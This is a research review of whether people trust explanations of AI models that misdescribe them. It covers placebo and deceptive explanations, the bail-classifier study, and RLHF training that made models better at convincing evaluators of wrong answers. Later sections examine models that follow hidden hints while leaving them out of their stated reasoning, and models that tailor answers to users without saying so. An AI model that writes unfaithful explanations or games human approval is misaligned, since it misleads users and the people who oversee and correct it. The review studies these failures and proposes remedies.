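Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, explain that simple explanations are generally more likely before anyone looks at the evidence, but complex ones often account for the evidence better. Which of these matters more depends on the case. *Opponent uses of simplicity and complexity in causal explanation* (2017) reports that people prefer simplicity more strongly when causes always produce their effects than when chance is involved, and more strongly for physical systems than for social ones. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*,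 a study of 544 adults, found that the preference was strongest when there were two independent effects to explain, modest when there was one, and reversed under another arrangement of causes.

It is hard to guess from this how people will treat a bank's model, because the model is a machine that gives the same application the same score every time, but its decisions are about people and money.

### Explanations of models

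Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested explanations that looked like the output of a machine learning system. They wrote sets of rules by hand, but told participants that a system had worked out from its data what individual aliens liked to eat or which medicines suited each alien. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether a changed input would make a recommendation right or wrong. The researchers recruited 900 people online but excluded more than half from the analysis, mainly for failing practice questions.

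Different versions of the rules had more lines, longer lines, more repeated terms or more newly defined concepts. Each extra line slowed participants by about one second, and each new concept by about six. Repeated terms made little difference. Giving a complicated condition its own name and definition, instead of leaving it inside a longer rule, slowed people by about 8 seconds for food and 13 for medicine, even though many writers would have considered the separate definition simpler.

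Participants also rated how hard each explanation was to use, on a scale from 1 to 5. Going from two lines to ten raised the difficulty rating by about 0.4 points, and going from one new concept to five raised it by 0.7 to 1 point. None of the changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, an earlier version of this research, also found that complexity slowed people down and lowered their satisfaction but had little effect on accuracy.

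A developer who chose between these rule sets by satisfaction would pick the shorter ones, although people answered about as well with the longer ones. But the participants were rating ease, and they had a reason to want easy questions because, as Lage and colleagues point out, online workers who finish faster earn more per hour. The shorter explanations were also just as accurate about the system, since in every version the rules were the whole system. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would accept a less faithful explanation because it is short.

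*Too much, too little, or just right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) comes closer to that choice. The study varied how sound and how complete a recommendation system's explanations were. An explanation is sound if everything it says about the system is true, and complete if it tells the whole truth. A loan letter that gives only one of five real reasons is sound but incomplete. Adding the other four and an invented one would make it complete but unsound.

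Kulesza and colleagues found that completeness mattered more than soundness for helping people understand accurately how the system worked. Adding certain kinds of information also made the explanations seem more worth the effort of reading. The study was qualitative and covered one kind of system, but its findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that users generally prefer short explanations. These users had a reason to keep reading, since they could use what they learned to correct the system's mistakes.

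Long explanations can also make people more confident in an answer without helping them judge whether it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people answers to exam and trivia questions from the language models GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Some answers came with a long explanation, typically of 64 to 115 words depending on the model. Others came with a short explanation of 24 to 34 words, or only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

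People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same sets of questions, so they contained information about the models' mistakes that people didn't get from the explanations.

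These participants mostly lacked the knowledge to check what they read. On the exam questions, which they also had to answer themselves, they followed the model 82% of the time, and when they gave a different answer, they were right only 33% of the time. The models are now several generations old, and experts would probably be harder to impress. But Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of clinical decision support in which overly detailed explanations had a similar effect on clinicians, increasing their trust and leading to over-reliance.

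People also differ in how much detail they want. In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a review for NIST, Broniatowski (2021) concludes that some people prefer to base decisions on detailed explanations and others on a gist, a simple statement of what the output means for them. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the gist is that the driver should see a mechanic, while the detailed explanation is that the car's program has detected an irregular flow of fuel.

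These differences correlate with personality and skills, so the average rating in a user study depends partly on whom the researchers recruit. If half the raters like detail and half dislike it, a long and a short explanation may get the same average score even though almost every rater prefers one to the other.

### What remains of the premise

In experiments, people favour a single cause when it accounts for everything and nobody has told them the probabilities, and they find short rules easier to use. But they rate fuller accounts of social events more highly, and longer answers from a language model make them more confident. These results don't support a preference as general as the strong and specific bias towards simpler descriptions that Gilpin and colleagues wrote of.

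A better version of the premise is that people have a rough idea of how much explanation a matter needs and favor explanations that seem sufficient. This fits both Lombrozo's aliens, where one disease was enough, and the question about China, where most people expected several causes. Herman's argument could still work then, because an explainer can make its explanations look sufficient by leaving out factors that mattered or adding factors that did not.

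The other half of the premise, that people favour explanations which agree with their existing beliefs, has only weak support here. In the first experiment by Zemla and colleagues, an explanation's perceived quality had a correlation of 0.47 with how well it fitted what the rater already knew, and 0.82 with how well its parts fitted each other. Agreement with prior knowledge no longer made a significant difference once the fit between parts was taken into account. But a reasonable person could believe most of those explanations, so experiments that give people a misleading explanation of a model are a more direct test.

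Preferring simplicity is often sensible. Diseases are rare, so a patient's symptoms are generally more likely to come from one disease than from two (Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, 2022). If each disease independently affects 5% of people, one person in 20 has a particular disease but only one in 400 has a particular pair. Chu and Tenenbaum modelled Pacer and Lombrozo's results and showed that probability alone can explain one form of the simplicity preference. Pacer and Lombrozo think the preference helps people predict and intervene, since a doctor who treats one underlying disease may remove several others. In their last experiment, people favoured the single underlying cause more when it produced its effects more reliably.

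These reasons apply less well to a large neural network. Rare diseases seldom occur together, but a network routinely combines many features in a single output, so it is not especially likely to have relied on only one or two. A computer can also compare each explanation's predictions with the model's, so no one has to guess which explanation is more accurate. It still makes sense to choose the simpler of two explanations that match the model equally well, or to accept a slightly worse match for the sake of simplicity when the reader has only a minute to decide.

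## Do people trust explanations that misdescribe the model?

To test whether people trust misleading explanations, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, built a model for bail decisions that people would reject if they could read it. They then gave people a misleading explanation of the model and asked whether they would use it. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. By law, the decision depends on whether the defendant is likely to flee or commit another crime. Lakkaraju and Bastani had court records of about 32,000 defendants, with 37 features for each, and knew which of them had fled or reoffended while on bail.

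### The bail experiment

Lakkaraju and Bastani began by asking 47 law students which features a bail program should use. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender but not the jail and court records. One of its rules labelled African American men who did not pay rent as risky. The classifier was a short list of if-then rules, so the researchers could show students the classifier itself and find out what they thought of it.

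In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the classifier or one of three rule lists that explained it. They then said whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court records | Agreement with the classifier | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | included | left out | 100% | 9.1% |
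| An explanation | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation | left out | left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation | left out | included | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so one student could change a percentage by about ten points. If 9.1% means one student in 11 and 70% means seven in 10, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred experiments. But the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, so the study is weak evidence that adding the features students wanted made them more trusting. Students' written reasons mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared. Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but most students who saw a list without race and gender trusted the model anyway.

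This is better evidence than the psychology experiments for Herman's premise that people favour explanations that match their expectations, but it does not match the premise exactly. The students were judging whether the model used the features that a bail program *ought* to use, and they may have had no particular expectation about which features it did use.

### Perfect agreement with the wrong feature

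A developer who chose among the three explanations by user approval would have picked one that hid the classifier's use of race and gender, which supports Herman's warning about user studies. But a developer who relied on agreement with the classifier's outputs would have learned little more. The explanation that mentioned race and gender scored highest, but only 0.7 percentage points above the one students trusted most, and it also cited jail and court records that the classifier never used.

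Outputs can match this closely because features are correlated. If race is correlated with postcode and income, a rule list that uses those two features can reproduce many of the decisions of a model based on race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove with a two-feature example that the match can be perfect.

Let $x_1$ be a feature that people want the model to use and $x_2$ a feature that they want it to ignore. In the data, $x_1$ follows a normal distribution centred on zero, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. The model $B$ looks only at the forbidden feature, while the explanation $E$ mentions only the wanted one:

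$$B(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_2 \ge 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad E(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_1 \ge 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The outputs differ only if one feature is negative and the other is not, which never happens in real cases because the two features are always equal. The explanation therefore agrees with the model on 100% of real cases, although the feature it names has no effect on the model. An invented case with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$ would expose the error, because the model returns 0 while the explanation predicts 1, but a score computed on real cases would never include it.

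The correlation does not have to be perfect. Suppose a reader accepts any explanation that disagrees with the model on at most 5% of cases, and the best available explanation disagrees on 2%. Suppose also that a stand-in model without the forbidden features would disagree with the real one on 1% of cases, and that removing those features from the best explanation of the stand-in would add another 1% of disagreement. Lakkaraju and Bastani's second theorem then guarantees an explanation without the forbidden features that disagrees with the real model on no more than

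$$2\% + 2 \times 1\% + 1\% = 5\%$$

of cases. The difference between the real model and the stand-in counts twice because the proof uses it once to bound how well the best explanation fits the stand-in, and again to get back to the real model. The reader would accept this explanation, even though the model uses features that the reader would forbid.

The study exposed the deception by comparing people who saw the explanations with people who saw the classifier. Without the second group, the explanation with 88% trust would have looked like a success. Most researchers can't include such a group, because they are explaining models that nobody can read.

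Lakkaraju and Bastani also let the six remaining students explore the model through an interactive explainer. A student could ask how the model treated defendants of different races and get back a set of rules for each race. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few to estimate a rate, but the result suggests that people can find a hidden factor if they can ask about it. These students had good reason to ask about race, and they would have been less likely to ask about a feature nobody suspected.

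### Explanations without content

People may also trust an explanation that contains no information about the model. Researchers test this with placebo explanations, which look like explanations but are empty. The idea goes back to *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), in which a researcher asked 120 people at a library copying machine to let the researcher go first. Some people heard only the request, some also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), and some heard an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). When the researcher had just five pages to copy, 60% agreed without a reason, 94% with the real reason and 93% with the empty one, according to the summary in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019).

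The copier experiment is more famous than its evidence deserves. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1984) partially replicated it. In the first study, with 82 people, compliance depended on the kind of reason the experimenter gave, which suggests that people listened to the content. A 2024 post on a statistics blog, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, points to this replication and criticises researchers in applied fields for still citing the original without scepticism.

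Eiband and colleagues tested whether the effect carries over to software. They asked 30 people to use a nutrition app to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and whose least favorite food was salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations, ten got placebo explanations such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," and ten got explanations that mentioned calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was.

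Four people chose the salad in the placebo group and four in the group with real explanations, but nobody did in the group without explanations. Eight of the ten people with placebo explanations also agreed that the explanations had made the algorithm's workings more understandable, although they had learned nothing about it. This is a good reason not to treat reported understanding as evidence of understanding. Real explanations did better than placebos when people were asked directly whether they trusted the algorithm. On a five-point scale, the median answer was 3 with no explanation, 4 with a placebo and 5 with a real explanation.

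Eiband and colleagues had only ten people per group, so they sensibly did not test for statistical significance. Their placebo was also flawed. The reason in it for following the recommendation, "since it was calculated by the algorithm", was empty, but it came with a promise that people would get the best result by doing so. The four people who chose salad said they wanted the best result for the mother.

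Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, used placebos in a much larger experiment that measured performance instead of trust. They showed 796 online workers explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices and asked which model would be more accurate in practice. Each worker made ten such choices. One model had learned from New York listings and the other from Los Angeles listings, and the researchers tested both on New York listings, where the Los Angeles model did worse. The explanations were bar charts of feature importance from SHAP or from ridge or lasso regression, two simple models that served as their own explanations. The placebo was a chart of random numbers in the same format.

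Workers chose correctly 61.6% of the time with SHAP, 54.8% with charts of random numbers, 54.2% with lasso and 50.9% with ridge. On the version of the data with more features, workers with random charts were right 60.2% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these workers ignored the charts and picked the model with the smaller displayed error, which would have been right in six of the ten cases. SHAP users scored 69.5% on the same data, almost 20 percentage points better than guessing but only about nine better than workers with random charts.

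### When a bad explanation loses trust

Explanations do not always increase trust. Papenmeier, in a master's thesis at the University of Twente, found that nonsensical explanations could reduce trust in a classifier, and that sensible-looking explanations did not make people trust a bad classifier. The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the explanations did. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to judge whether a Eurovision song had been a winner or a loser. Some of them received "bogus" explanations from an AI, which were plausible but did not reflect how it worked. These people were less likely to follow the AI than those who got no explanation, and people generally stayed with their own intuitions.

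In these two experiments, people could also judge the model by the classifier's accuracy or by an opinion about the song, while the law students had only the rule list. Misleading explanations may therefore work best on the people who need explanations most, those who can't judge the model in any other way.

Judging a model by how sensible its explanation looks can also lead people to trust it too little. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people used an image classifier whose explanations either made sense to humans or did not. People given the less meaningful explanations significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, even though they had seen how it performed. A true explanation of an accurate model's strange methods might therefore earn less trust than a false explanation that gives familiar reasons.

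### Explanations by language models

A language model can write a fluent reason for almost any answer, including one it reached for a different reason. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tested this on four models by adding a sentence to multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that an expert had concluded a particular wrong option was right. The models then chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When the researchers asked for explanations afterwards, three of the models attributed the answer to the added sentence in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

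Readers seem to have trouble telling unfaithful explanations from genuine ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people saw one response at a time and rated responses with unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones.

Palod and colleagues also ran their own experiment. They gave 125 high school graduates hard science and mathematics problems with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for judging correctly which were right. Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw R1's written reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments after R1 had answered, and it had no access to the process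 that produced R1's answers. R1's written reasoning may not describe that process faithfully either. Still, participants rated R1's reasoning and the summaries as the least helpful for understanding how the answer had come about.

Participants who saw only the answer accepted about 61% of the right answers and 53% of the wrong ones. Adding an argument for the answer raised these figures to 75% and 58%. Palod and colleagues call such explanations "persuasive but not informative". That seems too strong, because acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones, though with 25 people per group neither increase is certain. With arguments on both sides, participants accepted 68% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones, making this the only format that clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers.

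### Good reasons for wrong answers

Other experiments give people convincing arguments for answers that the researchers know to be wrong. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 Americans to rate 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI system's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could change their rating. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3.

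A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points and lowered belief in true ones by about 1.7. Adding a reason increased these effects by 0.3 and 0.7 points, so most of the total effect came from the verdict. When a reason did not logically support the verdict, people were less likely to believe a false headline. People who considered themselves knowledgeable were no less misled, and on false headlines they believed the deceptive explanation slightly more.

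Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Part of this difference may come from the scale. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4.5 can move up by only half a point when an honest explanation confirms it, but can move down by 3.5 points when a deceptive one disputes it. (The trivia results need extra caution. In an example in the paper, the researchers treat "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that it is orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange.)

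Arguments can change people's minds about common-sense questions. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, collected 3,000 ratings of answers to questions such as where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o wrote an argument for each answer, an argument against it, or both. The researchers chose GPT-4o because four annotators found its arguments the most convincing, which is a small example of selecting a model by human approval. On a five-point scale, a supporting argument raised the average rating of wrong answers by about 0.46 points, but it lowered the rating of right answers by 0.26 points on one set of questions and 0.44 on the other. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people wonder why it needs an argument.

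Together, these changes made it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones. Right answers still got higher average ratings, but the gap fell from 1.76 points to 1.03 on one set of questions and from 1.94 to 1.05 on the other.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, asked 205 people to rate how much they trusted answers to questions in subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each person saw 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones, all with explanations, and said what they based each rating on. They said they relied on the explanation in about 65% of cases, and in those cases trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When they relied on their own knowledge, it averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

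Fan and colleagues removed the explanations that seemed least trustworthy before the experiment, so the near tie only shows what selected explanations can do. Participants also chose for themselves whether to report relying on knowledge or on the explanation. Someone who spotted a mistake would naturally report relying on knowledge, which leaves the people who noticed nothing in the explanation group. An average of 4.5 is also only slightly above the midpoint of this scale.

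Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, cite Palta's and Fan's experiments as evidence that people often find self-explanations persuasive when the model is wrong. But in both experiments, the researchers told a language model which answer to support, so the texts argued for an assigned answer rather than describing how a model had reached it. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong answer can come with a faithful explanation. The experiments therefore measure how well fluent reasons can persuade people of a wrong answer, and provide only indirect evidence about whether people notice when an explanation misdescribes a model.

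More persuasive explanations do not necessarily make people more likely to follow an AI. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but the effect shrank with the extremely persuasive one, perhaps because people found it unconvincing.

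No style of explanation made people's decisions more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw explanations followed both right and wrong predictions more often, which may be why the extra trust did not help. Marusich and colleagues had predicted that more persuasive explanations would make decisions less accurate, but this did not happen.

### Which flaws do people notice?

People are better at spotting errors when they can check an explanation against something. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a chatbot that made statements about a dataset. Some users could see citations that highlighted where a statement and the data disagreed. These users appeared to give incorrect statements lower accuracy ratings than did users who saw the chatbot's code or no explanation. Users who saw the code had to trace the logic themselves, and some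 missed the errors.

The type of flaw also matters. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) put errors into a model's written reasoning and asked people to judge it. People spotted contradictions and invented facts much more easily than omissions. Their trust depended most on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed. The difficulty of spotting omissions fits the bail experiment, where two of the explanations left out race and gender. Readers can see a contradiction in the text, but to discover a missing factor they have to compare the explanation with the model or know what to ask.

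## Does selecting for human approval favour persuasion over accuracy?

The third premise of Herman's argument is that researchers who choose explainers by human approval will tend to choose persuasive ones. The bail experiment showed that a misleading explanation can win trust, but that isn't enough to establish the premise. If the explanations people like best are usually also the most faithful, choosing by approval does no harm.

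### What a rating-based selector keeps

Suppose a bank's model refused an applicant mainly because of their postcode. Explanation A gives the postcode as the reason and correctly predicts the model's decision on 95% of similar applications. Explanation B gives high debts as the reason and does so on 80%. Raters see only the two texts, and six in ten prefer B because debts are a familiar reason for refusing a loan.

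A bank that asks one rater will keep B 60% of the time. If it asks 101 raters and follows the majority, it will keep B about 98% of the time. The extra raters make the bank more certain of what people prefer, but they add no information about the model. A program that compared each explanation's predictions with the model's would keep A.

With many candidates, the outcome depends on how plausibility and fidelity vary together. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between them across the candidates. If both are normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from their averages, the best-liked of $n$ candidates has an expected fidelity of

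$$E[F] = \rho \, m_n$$

where $m_n$ is the expected value of the largest of $n$ random draws from a standard normal distribution. For 16 candidates, $m_n$ is about 1.77. If $\rho$ is 0.3, the winner is about half a standard deviation more faithful than the average candidate. If $\rho$ is −0.3, it is half a standard deviation less faithful. If $\rho$ is zero, approval picks an explanation of average fidelity, although a selector that measured fidelity could have had one 1.77 standard deviations better.

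So selecting for approval favours explanations that are less faithful than average only when people tend to dislike the faithful ones. This is most likely when the model relies on something readers would object to, such as race in the bail classifier.

Developers of recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products, openly choose persuasion as a goal. In *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems*, Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022) surveyed more than 100 papers and list persuasiveness as one of four standard aims of evaluation, separate from transparency. An explanation is persuasive if it makes users more likely to click or buy, whether or not it accurately reflects the model. They accept that the two aims can conflict, since an explanation meant to sell has to highlight the features that promote sales. A shop that tests two explanations on its customers and keeps the one that leads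 to more purchases is using the selector described above, and it gets the persuasive explanation it wanted. Herman is concerned about researchers who use the same selector but believe they are selecting for transparency.

### Training on human ratings

Herman imagined this selection happening slowly, as researchers published and copied well-rated methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models, does it automatically. People rate or compare a model's responses, and developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict those judgements. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher on the reward model. If raters overlook a certain kind of mistake, the reward model probably won't penalise it either.

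In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model more accurate or only more convincing. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew whether a response came from the model before or after RLHF.

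| Task | What training rewarded | Rise in approval | Wrong responses accepted, before | Wrong responses accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

True accuracy barely rose in any of the three settings. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not getting lazier. The model's arguments had become more consistent, and its invented evidence more believable. Its faulty programs had become harder to read and more often passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote. One program passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set.

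As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness alone. Accuracy improved, and people's acceptance of wrong responses rose much less. But the models' arguments for their answers were generally unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure, because the reward did not depend on how well the models explained themselves.

### A dispute about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and argue that faults in the set-up may have produced much of the effect. During training, the program cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model was never given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but not for its accuracy. When the critics repeated the original training, the resulting model gave the same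 letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then restored the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with people. In the programming task, the cuts affected only about a third of the problems, so this criticism applies less to that result.

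In a reply included in a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, the original researchers say that cutting long texts is common in popular training software, and that withholding the story imitates human raters who don't have time to check a long document.

The critique considerably weakens the experiment as evidence about ordinary RLHF, but it weakens Herman's premise less. A rater with the full story can check an answer, but people who rate an explanation of a model can't look inside the model to check it. They are in much the same position as the reward model that never saw the story. The critics expected such a reward model to favour plausible-sounding arguments, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

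Both teams checked whether answers and programs were correct, but neither measured fidelity, which is whether the arguments described how the model had chosen its answer. The experiment shows what can happen when approval and truth diverge, but it is only indirect evidence about explainers, which describe a separate model's outputs.

### When the honest explanation admits a fault

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, came closer to testing explanations. They gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B algebra problems along with a "math book" containing the solutions, and told it not to use the solutions. In another task, they asked it to choose a male or female pronoun for a sentence about someone such as a toolmaker, and told it to ignore stereotypes about professions. To find out whether the model used the forbidden information anyway, they removed that information and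 checked whether the answer changed.

The reward model scored correct answers highly, but gave them lower scores when the explanation mentioned using the book. Ferreira and colleagues then sampled 16 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. In the pronoun task, this raised the share of stereotyped answers from 56.7% to 72.4%, while the share of explanations that acknowledged a stereotype rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%. In the algebra task, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6% and mentions of the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The algebra result is harder to interpret because the model's lead over a version without the solution shrank slightly, so some of the improvement may have come just from picking better answers.

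They also trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model towards responses like the preferred one in a pair and away from responses like the rejected one. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the answer depended on the forbidden information and the explanation didn't mention it. In the pronoun task, the share of unfaithful explanations rose from 13.7% to 20.8% with the larger of two reward models, but stayed about the same, at 13.2%, with the smaller one. The effect therefore depends on which responses the reward model scores higher, as the correlation $\rho$ would suggest.

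The best evidence for the mechanism is that the remedy worked in one task by giving the scorer a fact about the model that the explanation had left out. Whenever removing the forbidden information changed an answer, Ferreira and colleagues added a sentence to the response saying that the model had used it, and then asked for a score. After training on these scores, the share of unfaithful explanations in the pronoun task fell to between 10.7% and 12.3%, below its starting level. The remedy made little difference in the algebra task.

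These scores came from reward models, not directly from people. The prompts also forbade using the information, so a faithful explanation had to include the fact that the model had broken a rule. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found a similar preference without such a rule. They collected pairs of responses that gave the same answer to the same question, but only one response in each pair mentioned that a hint had influenced it. GPT-4o, standing in for a reward model, rated the response that left out the hint's influence higher in 63 to 71% of cases, excluding ties. Some prompts warned the model against bias, but the preference also appeared with prompts that didn't. Choosing the shorter response favoured unfaithful ones even more, selecting them 69 to 82% of the time. Rewarding brevity can therefore remove the part of an explanation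 that mentions the real cause. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls reward models' general tendency to favour plausible explanations over faithful ones "faithfulness bias".

### Hints that explanations leave out

Chua and Evans used a test that Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023. Like the experiment in *What Would Falsify It?*, it adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D." If the answer switches to D, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should say so. A second language model usually judges whether the explanation does. Models sometimes change their answers for no apparent reason, but Chua and Evans found that this happened only 1 to 5% of the time. *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions, which further reduce the risk that a model gives the hinted answer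 by chance.

Turpin and colleagues found that hints often changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two reasoning models, which write long working before they answer, and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*. Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available parameters and got rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The exact rates depend heavily on the method used to judge the explanations, since three methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

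Young also compared the models' working with the answers they wrote afterwards. By a count of keywords, the models acknowledged the hint in their working about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. Young suggests the models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers are also shorter, which could explain part of the gap. Either way, a rater who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

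Newer models still follow hints without mentioning them in their written reasoning. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on questions they could usually answer correctly. All eleven followed simple hints more often than chance would explain. GPT-5.5 concealed this the most. It followed a hint without mentioning it 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same option with no hint. For two other models the difference was only 3 points. When the models had to do a calculation to decode the hint, the rate at which they followed it without mentioning it fell close to chance for most of them. A model that needs to write out its working to reach an answer has less freedom to write something that merely pleases the reader.

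Models can also adapt to the reader without disclosing it, which is close to what Herman meant by persuasion. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's leanings, such as liberal or conservative politics, and looked for answers that followed them. All 15 were less likely to state that they were tailoring the answer when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails or browsing history, than when a summary stated it. They were also less likely to do so when the information came from a software tool instead of the user's message. A liberal and a conservative could each receive an agreeable answer with reasoning that never mentions their politics.

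None of this proves that training on approval caused the omissions, but one comparison by Chua and Evans suggests it may have. DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of the professor's opinion 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. Developers trained R1 mainly by rewarding correct answers, regardless of its reasoning, while they usually train ordinary models with reward models that score the whole response. However, R1 also writes much longer explanations, and the two models differ in other ways.

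Dhoot and colleagues could follow a single model, OLMo-3, through training because its developers had released versions from successive stages. After training on example responses, the model often worked out the right answer, noticed that the hint disagreed, and said that it was giving in. After DPO, it followed hints less often, but when it did, it was more likely to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own. A final stage of reinforcement learning did not undo this. However, the pairs of responses used in DPO need not come from human raters, and the study tested one family of models on one set of questions. There is also some evidence on the other side. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that an experiment by McMillan and colleagues found that RLHF can improve fidelity in certain settings.

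Selecting explanations for approval can therefore favour unfaithful ones, especially when a faithful one would reveal something raters dislike. We are uncertain how often this happens in ordinary training, because the clearest experiments used planted hints and forbidden information.

### Rewarding fidelity or checkability

Developers can also reward fidelity itself. Cheah and colleagues inserted a word or phrase into a question and recorded whether the model's answer changed. In one of their examples, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says the motive is to be helpful. If the question says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late and the model now says the motive is to take credit, the explanation should mention the secrecy. Let $I$ be 1 if the insertion changed the answer and 0 otherwise, and let $M$ be 1 if the explanation mentioned it and 0 otherwise. The reward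 is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M = I \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

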